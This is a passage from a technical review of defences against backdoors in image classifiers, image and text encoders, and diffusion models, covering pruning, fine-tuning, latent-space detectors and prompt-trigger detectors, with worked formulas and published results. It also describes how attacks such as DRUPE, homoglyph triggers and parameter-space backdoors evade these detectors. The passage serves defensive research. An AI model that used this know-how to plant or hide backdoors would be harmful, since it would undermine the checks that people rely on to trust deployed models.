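For example, a layer might have five channels with values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0, with u set to 1.5. The mean is 1.6, and the squared distances from it are 0.36, 0.25, 0.49, 0.36 and 5.76. Their average is 1.444, so the standard deviation is 1.20. The threshold is 1.6 + 1.5 × 1.20 = 3.4, and CLP deletes the last channel because its value is above that.

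If the values are instead 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.7, the mean is still 1.6, but the standard deviation is only 0.09 and the threshold is 1.73, so CLP deletes nothing. The layer amplifies as much as before on average, but CLP can't detect a backdoor whose effect is spread this evenly across channels.

Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. Neither setting could delete a channel in the five-channel example, because no value in a set of K can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 2 for five channels. With u = 3, the rule can never delete anything from a layer of ten channels or fewer. Most layers of an image network have many more channels than that, but the layer that produces a four-channel latent may not.

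The rule can also delete channels from clean networks, so a deleted channel doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. If the values followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed the threshold at u = 3, which is six or seven of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons.

CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It cut the average ASR from 98.7 to 2.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5 to 1.9 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy fell by about one point or less. The best u depends on the type of network. For VGG-16, an older classifier, it was about 9, which didn't work for the other networks.

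### Fine-tuning, FT-SAM and I-BAU

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean images. It adjusts the weights w to minimise the loss L(w) on those images, in the hope that the backdoor fades as the weights change.

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data often barely changes its weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 passes over 5 per cent of the clean training data. The trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7 to 82.2 per cent. The classifier already did well on clean images, so the gradients were tiny and barely changed the weights. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others.

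Zhu and colleagues had noticed that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, adds sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The objective is

minimise over w: max L(w + e), subject to ‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ρ

Here e is a disturbance of the weights, ρ limits its size, and T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight. At each step, the defender estimates the worst disturbance, computes the gradient at the disturbed weights, and applies it to the original ones. Because of T, the disturbance of each weight is proportional to the weight's square times its gradient. A weight of 2.0 is therefore disturbed 100 times as much as a weight of 0.2 with the same gradient. Training then changes large weights much more than plain fine-tuning would.

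I-BAU disturbs the images instead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, set the objective as

minimise over w: max (1/n) · Σ L(f(x(i) + d), y(i)), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ C

where f is the classifier with weights w, x(1) to x(n) are clean images, y(i) is the correct label of x(i), and C limits the size of the pattern d. The inner search finds a single pattern that causes as many errors as possible when added to every image. The outer step changes the weights so that the pattern stops working. Ordinary adversarial training looks similar but computes a separate pattern for each image, whereas a trigger usually has to work on all of them.

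I-BAU's inner search is related to trigger inversion, but it needs no target class because it looks for a pattern that makes the model misclassify images into any wrong class. I-BAU uses this pattern to retrain the model, not to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues got erratic results when they simply alternated between the two steps and repeated the experiment 20 times. The best pattern changes whenever the weights do, so I-BAU includes an estimate of that change in each update (the "implicit hypergradient" of the title). They report that I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean images.

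### How the results held up

Three of these papers tested overlapping sets of defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average ASR in per cent after each defence.

| Defence | Wu and Wang, 500 clean images | Zheng and colleagues, 500 clean images | Zhu and colleagues, 2,500 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.4 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3 | 39.3 | 21.7 |
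| ANP | 1.2 | 18.2 | 30.1 |
| CLP | not tested | 2.8 | not tested |
| I-BAU | not tested | not tested | 5.7 |
| FT-SAM | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |

The papers used different attacks and settings, so small differences mean little. But in each column the paper's own method did best, and ANP did far worse when other people ran it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it left the ASR at 97 per cent for one attack. ANP needs careful tuning, which its developers were presumably best placed to do.

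Even with plain fine-tuning, the results depend on the settings. When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the average ASR fell from 12.4 to 3.0 per cent. But the loss of accuracy also doubled, from 3.5 to 7.0 points. A defender who can't measure the ASR would see only the greater loss of accuracy.

Results also vary widely between attacks, which averages don't show. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.3 per cent for a backdoor that warps the image, but left it at 93.9 per cent for another. The trigger search in the previous section missed this kind of warping backdoor, so plain fine-tuning can easily remove some backdoors that are hard to find.

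Attackers adapted to these defences too. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that weight-based defences removed most existing stealthy backdoors, then built one that withstood four pruning and five fine-tuning methods. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that backdoors placed directly in a model's weights can survive fine-tuning and compression.

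### Adapting the methods to a VAE encoder

ANP, FT-SAM and I-BAU all rely on a classification loss, and a VAE encoder has no labels to classify. The obvious substitute is the reconstruction error, the difference between an image x and the copy that the decoder D restores from the encoder's latent E(x):

L = average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Liu and colleagues made this change when they adapted ANP to their backdoored encoder. The inner step disturbs the encoder's channels to make the restored images as bad as possible. For the three fine-tuning methods, Liu and colleagues trained the VAE for 10 passes over 8,000 clean generated images, using the original latent diffusion model's training objective.

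Two latents can decode to nearly identical pictures and still lead the reversed diffusion to different starting noise. A defence could therefore damage watermark reading while keeping reconstruction error low. To detect this damage, the defender can also measure the true positive rate (TPR) on clean watermarked images and use it to decide when to stop pruning.

The substitute may also fail to expose the backdoor. In a classifier, disturbing a backdoor neuron produces the wrong label, which raises the loss sharply. In an encoder, disturbing an ordinary channel that carries brightness or colour may raise the reconstruction error as much as disturbing a backdoor channel. ANP would then delete channels the encoder needs. If activating the backdoor changes the latent but hardly affects the restored picture, the reconstruction error would not help ANP identify the channels responsible.

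I-BAU raises a different problem because it trains a model to ignore small added patterns. This suits a classifier, whose label should stay the same when a pattern is added, but an encoder's latent should change slightly because the pattern is part of the picture it has to compress. If the defender trains the encoder to restore the original image from the altered one, it learns to discard fine detail, and the watermark reader needs an accurate latent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, I-BAU badly damaged watermark reading.

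CLP is the easiest to apply to an encoder because it needs no loss, but the architecture complicates it. Zheng and colleagues' classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by fixed amounts after training, so a defender can include the rescaling in the weights. Stable Diffusion's VAE uses group normalisation, which recomputes the rescaling for every image, and a bound computed from the convolution weights alone omits it. ANP has a related difficulty because, in networks with batch normalisation, Wu and Wang perturb the normalisation parameters instead of the weights.

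Liu and colleagues tried a range of settings for CLP (u from 0.5 to 5) and ANP (mask thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9). This favours the defence, since a real defender would have to pick one setting without knowing the ASR. Their test of dormant-channel pruning looks less favourable. They list a rate of 0.15 per cent and 20 steps, which comes to about 3 per cent of the channels if the rate applies to each step. They also tested pruning and fine-tuning separately, although the 2018 results suggest that the combination is stronger. None of the six methods reliably removed their backdoor, but pruning more channels or combining pruning with fine-tuning might work better.

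### Comparing weights with a reference

A defender could also compare the encoder's weights with those of a reference encoder instead of searching for suspicious channels. The reference is necessary because weights have no "correct" values by themselves. CLP works without one only because it compares channels within a layer.

If the supplier claims to use a public encoder unchanged, comparing file hashes can confirm that the copy is exact. If the hashes don't match, any difference in the weights too large to come from numerical precision contradicts the claim.

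Most suppliers could truthfully say that they fine-tuned the encoder on their own images. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the weights, usually nearly all of them by a small amount, so the defender has to know how large a difference is normal. Suppose that in one layer, several encoders fine-tuned without a backdoor differ from the original by 0.8 to 1.2 units. A suspect encoder that differs by 1.1 looks ordinary. One that differs by 3.0 looks odd, but the supplier may have trained it for longer or with a higher learning rate.

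Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 150 encoders for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Fifty were fine-tuned without a backdoor, fifty had a simple backdoor of an older type, and fifty had the new one. They used t-SNE on each of 27 convolutional layers. This method places similar items close together on a flat map. The encoders with the simple backdoor formed a separate group, so comparing weights can work, but those with the new backdoor overlapped with the clean ones. Liu and colleagues call this only qualitative evidence. A t-SNE map can lose differences that a test designed to find them would detect.

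Comparing weights one by one makes little sense for an encoder trained from scratch. In a simple network, swapping two channels in one layer, along with the matching connections in the next, moves many weights but leaves every output unchanged. Two training runs without a backdoor can end up with their channels in different orders, and they usually learn somewhat different functions too. The distance between two encoders' weights is therefore almost useless for detecting a backdoor, so the defender has to compare the encoders' outputs for the same images.

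## How do defences that examine the latent space work?

A backdoor has to change a network's internal values or its output to have any effect, even if its trigger is invisible and the weights look ordinary. Latent-space defences look for that change, but it is hard to know what kind of change to expect.

The methods also differ in what the defender needs. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need a set of images that already includes some with the trigger. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and DECREE can test a model for a backdoor before anyone has seen a triggered image. DeDe and BackdoorIDS check incoming images one at a time.

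### Splitting a class into two groups

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, considered a company that trains a classifier on data from untrusted sources. An attacker has slipped in pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. The finished classifier gives these pictures and real speed limit signs the same label, but for different reasons. In one case it has recognised a speed limit sign, and in the other a stop sign with a sticker. The difference should be visible in the activations, which are the output values of the neurons. The method has five steps:

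1. Run the training images through the classifier and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Sort the images by label.
3. For each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per image.
4. Split the images into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
5. Decide whether one of the groups consists of triggered images.

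The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The groups' sizes are one clue, since clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent triggered images usually split 85 to 15. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for classes with triggered images and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap. The most reliable check was to train a new classifier without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. The new classifier tends to label the stickered stop signs as stop signs, which shows that their original labels were false.

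On handwritten digits, with triggers in 10 per cent of the data, the grouping was correct for 99.97 per cent of images. The same method applied to the raw pixels was correct for only 58.6 per cent, so the network had made the triggered images much easier to separate.

The silhouette score did less well in later work. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to backdoors found in ordinary models rather than planted there. Image sets with and without triggered images got similar scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggered images.

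### Scoring outliers

Spectral signatures also work on one class at a time, but give each image a score. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the average representation r̄ of a class, where a representation r(i) is the list of activations for image i. They then find the direction v along which the representations vary most, using singular value decomposition. The outlier score of an image is

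τ(i) = ((r(i) − r̄) · v)²

Suppose 19 images have the value 0 along this direction and one has the value 10. The mean is 0.5, so each of the 19 images scores 0.25 and the last one scores 90.25. If ten images had the value 0 and ten had the value 10, the mean would be 5 and every image would score 25. The method therefore works only if the triggered images are a minority.

The defender estimates the maximum number of triggered images, deletes 1.5 times that many images, starting with those that have the highest scores, and retrains the network.

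This works if the triggered images lie far enough from the clean ones to determine the main direction. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let ε be the share of triggered images, and suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The scores separate the groups reliably if their means are at least

√(6/ε) · σ

apart. For ε = 5 per cent this is 11σ, and for 1 per cent it is 24σ, so rarer triggers have to stand out more for the guarantee to hold. In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 triggered images in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. After deletion and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same scores to models that process program code.

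The method can fail when the planted images lie close to the clean ones in the latent space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 images, including 100 such planted images. The defender knew which class to examine and removed 135 images, but in most tests none of them was planted. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 17 planted ones, so the planted images must have been unusually close to the middle of the class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations of planted and clean images also separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel, although Tran and colleagues succeeded with such triggers.

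A regulator with a VAE encoder has no classes to work with and no images known to contain the trigger. They could treat all the images submitted to a watermark reader as one class, but the main direction of variation would probably reflect something ordinary, such as brightness.

### Comparing two distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a general statistical test for whether two collections of numbers come from the same distribution. Let F₁(t) be the share of numbers in the first collection that are no larger than t, and F₂(t) the same for the second. The test uses the largest gap between these two cumulative curves:

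D = max over t of |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

For the collections 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, 6, the gap first reaches its largest value at t = 2. Half of the values in the first collection are at most 2, but none in the second are, so D = 0.5.

With n and m numbers in the two collections, the test rejects the idea of a common distribution at the 5 per cent level if D exceeds about

1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

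This threshold becomes tiny for latents. If a defender compares the 16,384 numbers of one Stable Diffusion latent with those of 1,000 reference images, a gap of 0.011 is enough for the test to reject the image. Almost any picture, with or without a trigger, will differ from the average of a thousand by that much. The formula also assumes that the numbers are independent, but neighbouring numbers in a latent are related. This is probably why the test rejected clean and triggered images alike when Liu and colleagues tried it.

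A defender could instead compute D for many clean images and set the threshold above nearly all of the resulting values. The test would still not account for each number's position in the latent or which image it belongs to.

### Learning from examples of backdoored models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced MNTD, which replaces a hand-picked clue with a trained detector. The defender trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with a wide variety of backdoors, and runs the same query inputs through all of them. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. The training also adjusts the queries to make the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible. The defender then runs the queries through the suspect model and gives the outputs to the meta-classifier.

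The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger, but the real backdoor has to resemble the examples in some way the meta-classifier has learned. To make evasion harder, the researchers chose part of the detector at random each time it ran. The detector reached an AUC of about 90 per cent against attackers who knew the rest of it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

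Applying MNTD to encoders takes a lot of computing time. Feng and colleagues say it requires 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and that creating one backdoored encoder from scratch takes 48 hours. At that rate, one machine would need about eleven years to create the backdoored encoders alone. Fine-tuning an existing encoder takes much less time, and Liu and colleagues used this method to obtain 100 clean and 100 backdoored encoders for their test.

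### DECREE: searching for a crowded spot

The encoders that Feng and colleagues studied return one embedding per image, and developers train them to give similar embeddings to different views of the same picture. Their detector relies on the cosine similarity between embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity among 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

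| Encoder | Images without trigger | Images with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding the trigger makes all the pictures slightly more alike, so a small increase in the similarity of their embeddings is normal. The backdoored encoder, however, gives every picture with the trigger nearly the same embedding as the attacker's target, which is an image (such as a photograph of a truck) or, for CLIP, a caption.

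DECREE searches for a small trigger that has this effect. It uses a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but needs no classes. If E is the encoder and x′(1) to x′(N) are clean images with the candidate trigger added, the problem is

minimise the sum of the mask values, subject to (1/N²) · Σ Σ cos(E(x′(p)), E(x′(q))) > 0.99

where the double sum covers all pairs of images p and q. A clean encoder has no crowded spot of this kind, so making its embeddings so similar requires covering much of each picture.

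DECREE has no other classes to compare the result with, so it divides the size of the trigger it finds by the largest possible size, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. It flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. In one test, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, which covers 9.8 per cent of the image. The search found a trigger with a ratio of only 0.037, and Feng and colleagues think this is because the encoder had learned only part of the square.

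They tested 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders.

| Training data | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet | image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image–caption pairs | image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image–caption pairs | caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

All three misses had captions as targets. An attack on captions uses several wordings, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a good photo of a truck", so the triggered images are less concentrated. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. Using 50 images gave almost the same result as using 1,000, and the images didn't have to come from the encoder's training data.

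These numbers apply to strong backdoors whose trigger is the same pattern for every image, because DECREE looks for a single pattern. For attacks with an image target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99 per cent of the time. DECREE missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image, with a ratio of about 0.23. When Feng and colleagues adapted two other attacks with image-wide triggers from classifiers to encoders, the backdoors worked only about 10 per cent of the time on a task with ten classes, which is no better than chance. They concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders, although CTRL is a counterexample.

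Feng and colleagues also built encoders meant to evade DECREE. The recovered trigger's ratio rose to 0.14, above the threshold, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.7 to 69.9 per cent, so evading DECREE seemed to weaken the attack. DRUPE, a later attack that narrows the gap between the embeddings of clean and triggered images, largely avoided this loss. In tests reported in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), DECREE didn't flag a DRUPE encoder whose backdoor worked on at least 96 per cent of triggered images.

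### DeDe: turning the embedding back into a picture

Hou and colleagues noticed that an embedding can blend in with those of clean images and still represent the wrong picture. If a backdoor makes the encoder give a picture of a cat an embedding typical of aeroplanes, a decoder that turns embeddings back into images should produce something like an aeroplane. The mismatch between this image and the input exposes the trigger.

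The defender trains this decoder on the suspect encoder, whose weights stay fixed. An embedding contains too little information to restore a whole picture, so the decoder also sees a few patches of the original, usually a tenth of its area. These help with colours and textures. Training minimises the squared difference between each image and its restored copy. When checking a new image, the defender hides about 99 per cent of it, so the decoder has to rely mainly on the embedding. DeDe flags the image if

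‖x − x̂‖² > 1.5 × (average error in training)

where x is the image and x̂ the restored copy. The training images need no labels and may even include a few triggered ones. In one case, training the decoder on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes.

The table gives the percentage of triggered images that DeDe caught, then the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged. Hou and colleagues trained the decoder either on images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor or on STL-10, an unrelated dataset. The last two attacks in the table target CLIP.

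| Attack | Decoder trained on the same dataset | Decoder trained on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1 / 6.9 | 97.2 / 2.8 |
| CTRL | 87.2 / 12.8 | 88.1 / 13.3 |
| DRUPE | 97.6 / 2.4 | 92.1 / 7.9 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 / 14.9 | 72.1 / 27.9 |

DeDe caught DRUPE easily, so narrowing the gap between embeddings did not hide the mismatch with the picture. But the two figures add up to about 100 in nearly every cell, which means that DeDe missed triggered images at about the same rate as it flagged clean ones. That would be an odd coincidence if the threshold had been fixed in advance, and it suggests that Hou and colleagues set it knowing which images had the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and for DRUPE it was still 0.997 with the same dataset and 0.976 with STL-10.

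Half of the images in this test carried a trigger. When Hou and colleagues lowered the share to 1 per cent, DeDe caught 98.5 per cent of the DRUPE images and flagged 3.1 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, 10,000 images would produce about 98 correct alarms and 307 false ones.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the picture bit by bit

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the encoder and the image being checked. It argues that an active trigger takes over the encoder's attention, so the rest of the picture barely affects the embedding. If a defender gradually covers the picture, the embedding should hardly move at first. It should then jump when enough of the trigger is covered to stop it working, because the encoder starts responding to the remaining picture. A clean image's embedding should drift more evenly.

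BackdoorIDS turns this into a rule:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and cover them one after another in random order.
2. Compute the embedding at each stage, but stop when three quarters of the patches are covered, because beyond that even clean images change abruptly.
3. Take the first five embeddings and compute the average distance between them, where distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity.
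4. Multiply this average by a scaling factor s to get a radius.
5. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that connects points through chains of neighbours within the radius. A chain can continue only through points with at least five points in their neighbourhood.
6. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are on average 0.01 apart and s is 5. The radius is then 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and if each later step is around 0.01, all the embeddings form one group. For a triggered image, the first five might be only 0.001 apart, which gives a radius of 0.005. A jump of 0.2 when the trigger stops working then splits the sequence into two groups. Because the radius is calculated from the image's own first embeddings, the defender needs no other images for comparison.

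Huang and colleagues compared this with DeDe and PatchProcessing on test sets in which 5 per cent of images had a trigger. The table again gives the percentage of triggered images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged. LLaVA-1.5 is a model that describes pictures in words.

| Attack | Encoder | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
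| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | 83.0 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 41.0 / 27.5 | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

DeDe did much worse in Huang and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. On DRUPE, it caught 70 per cent of the triggered images, compared with 92 to 98 per cent in the developers' tests, and on BadVision it flagged clean images four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues used different test images and some different encoders, and trained the decoder on STL-10 throughout. They attribute the poor results to DeDe's dependence on suitable training images and the difficulty of restoring complex pictures. BackdoorIDS has not yet had a similar independent test.

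DRUPE was also the hardest attack for BackdoorIDS, which missed 109 of 632 triggered images. The method reacts to a working trigger, and the backdoor worked on only about half of the missed images, compared with 90 per cent of the detected ones. About 8 per cent of all the triggered images both escaped detection and had the intended effect.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. In the BadEncoder test, BackdoorIDS correctly flagged about 1,250 images and wrongly flagged about 4,300. Using larger patches, in a grid of 8 × 8 instead of 16 × 16, cut the false alarms for BadCLIP on the vision transformer from 25.8 to 6.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of triggered images caught from 95.8 to 86.4 per cent. A larger scaling factor, s, also reduces both the false alarms and the share caught. Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for the small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so a defender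 with a different type of encoder would have to find a suitable value first.

### What happens without a single target

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label every triggered picture a truck. The encoder then has to give all these pictures embeddings that the classifier associates with trucks. These embeddings therefore tend to gather in one place and no longer depend much on what the pictures show. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and DECREE look for the gathering. DeDe and BackdoorIDS look for the weakened dependence on the picture, so they can still catch many DRUPE images. MNTD doesn't explicitly assume either effect, but if all its examples have a single target, it may learn to recognise only that kind of backdoor.

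A backdoor that hides watermarks doesn't need to make triggered latents cluster together, so they can stay as varied as clean ones. Liu and colleagues tried activation clustering, the KS test and MNTD on a backdoor of this type, and none detected it reliably. They didn't try spectral signatures, DECREE, DeDe or BackdoorIDS, so the discussion of those four below is inferred from how they work.

DECREE would probably have the most trouble detecting a backdoor whose triggered latents are as varied as clean ones. It accepts a candidate trigger only if the average similarity between the triggered latents exceeds 0.99, so it would reject the attacker's own trigger even if the search found it. Spectral signatures work only if the average triggered latent is clearly different from the average clean one. If the backdoor changes each latent differently, the changes may largely cancel out in the average.

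DeDe might also fail because a VAE encoder keeps far more detail than the encoders in Hou and colleagues' tests. A latent can cause the watermark reader to give a wrong result while still decoding to nearly the right picture, so the reconstruction error would stay low. DeDe would much more easily catch a backdoor like the one Salem and colleagues planted in an autoencoder, which made it return a fixed image or an inverted one.

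The outcome for BackdoorIDS is harder to predict. In a 512 × 512 image, each of its patches measures 32 × 32 pixels and corresponds to 4 × 4 positions in the latent. If the triggered latent still depends on the picture, covering the first few patches should change it about as much as it would change a clean one, so the radius would not be unusually small. The latent could still jump when the trigger stops working, perhaps by enough to exceed the radius. But a VAE encoder works largely region by region, so the trigger might instead stop working in one region after another, without any single jump.

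## How are text encoders checked, and what do the checks miss?

When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored text encoder returns vectors that represent something other than what the user typed, and the denoiser generates an image from them as it would from any others.

### One letter changes the picture

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, presented the first backdoor attacks, by their own account, on the text encoders of image generators. In their main example, a user asks Stable Diffusion for boats on a lake, but a Cyrillic "o" has replaced a Latin one in the prompt. The two letters look the same on screen, although they have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text. The model draws the singer Rick Astley instead of the boats. (Rickrolling is an internet prank that unexpectedly sends people to one of his music videos.)

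The user may be the victim here, since an online tool for improving prompts could insert the letter without their knowledge. In the watermark scenario, by contrast, users add the trigger on purpose.

The backdoor can replace the whole prompt with a hidden one, as in this example. It can also add a single attribute, such as a style, and leave the rest of the picture as the user described it. Several detectors are worse at catching backdoors that make such small changes.

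Software can easily spot a Cyrillic letter in an English word, even if people can't. But Struppek and colleagues point out that emojis, acronyms and ordinary words can also be triggers, and a filter can't ban those.

A defender could instead insert every possible token (a word or part of a word) into a set of prompts and check whether the encoder's vectors for those prompts become unusually alike. DECREE searches for the same crowding in image encoders. CLIP's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so trying them one by one is feasible, but finding a two-token trigger this way could mean testing 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The test would also work poorly for a backdoor that only adds an attribute, because the prompts' vectors would stay varied.

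Most published detectors run an incoming prompt through the generator and look for something unusual in the denoiser or the finished picture, rather than examining the encoder by itself. They can therefore also detect backdoors in the denoiser, but only when a triggered prompt arrives.

### How words influence the denoiser

Many of these detectors use cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that combines the prompt with the picture. At each denoising step, it computes a score for every pairing of a picture region with a token. The result for all regions is

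R = softmax(S) · V

where S contains the scores and V contains what each token contributes. The softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a region has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first token has the most influence there. One token's weights across all regions form its attention map, which shows where in the picture that token matters.

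### Pictures, attention maps and neurons

UFID needs only the finished pictures. It makes several altered versions of a prompt, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. As with STRIP, a result that hardly changes is suspicious. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, UFID typically generates four pictures per prompt, so at 50 denoising steps per picture, checking one prompt takes 200 steps.

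T2IShield examines the attention maps. In a clean prompt, "cat" and "sofa" should affect different regions. Its developers noticed that a trigger can pull the other tokens' maps towards a common pattern. One version of T2IShield, FTT, measures this with

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M(i) − M̄‖

where M(i) is the map of token i, M̄ is the average map and L is the number of tokens. A low value is suspicious. Suppose a picture has only two regions and the maps of three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The average map is (0.5, 0.5), and F is 0.47. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), F drops to 0.09. The other version, CDA, compares how the maps vary together, which can reveal subtler changes.

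NaviT2I masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the denoiser's neuron activations change early in denoising. It adjusts for how much each token contributes to the prompt's meaning, since masking "cat" should matter more than masking "the". If a token's adjusted effect still exceeds a threshold set using clean prompts, NaviT2I flags the prompt.

### Scaling the attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the attention instead of the prompt. Their detector, SET, multiplies the scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

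R(λ) = softmax(λ · S) · V

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, setting λ to 0.2 makes the weights more equal, at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Setting it to 7 gives the first token more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. SET uses λ values of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. For each value, step and selected layer, it records the mean squared difference between R(λ) and the ordinary result R(1).

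A small neural network compresses these differences into a point z. SET learns from 1,000 clean prompts where such points normally lie, using a centre c and a radius r. It adjusts the network and the radius to minimise

r² + (1/(νN)) · Σ max(0, ‖z(i) − c‖² − r²)

where N is the number of clean prompts and ν controls how many of them may lie outside the sphere. SET flags a new prompt if its point is outside. The defender needs access to the denoiser's internal values but no examples of triggered prompts.

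Li and colleagues prove that for λ close to 1, the average difference is approximately Γ · (λ − 1)², where Γ measures a group's sensitivity to scaling. If clean and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, scaling separates their averages. They do not prove that the values differ, and SET uses scaling factors far from 1, so the evidence for SET is mainly experimental.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. Of the five attacks, Rickrolling and IBA put the backdoor in the text encoder, while VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit put it in the denoiser. The table gives each detector's AUC, in per cent, for distinguishing triggered prompts from clean ones.

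| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| T2IShield, FTT | 99.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

Four of the five detectors were nearly perfect on Rickrolling. CDA's AUC on IBA was 5.5 per cent, whereas random scores would give about 50. CDA separated the prompts but scored the triggered ones as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUC to 94.5 per cent but ruined CDA's results on Rickrolling, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

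On IBA, SET classified only 64.9 per cent of prompts correctly, against 50 per cent for random guessing, despite an AUC of 92.9 per cent. It usually gave triggered prompts higher scores than clean ones, but the radius it had learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold. SET had the same problem on EvilEdit, with an AUC of 83.4 per cent and an accuracy of 65.1 per cent.

### Predicting the next denoising step

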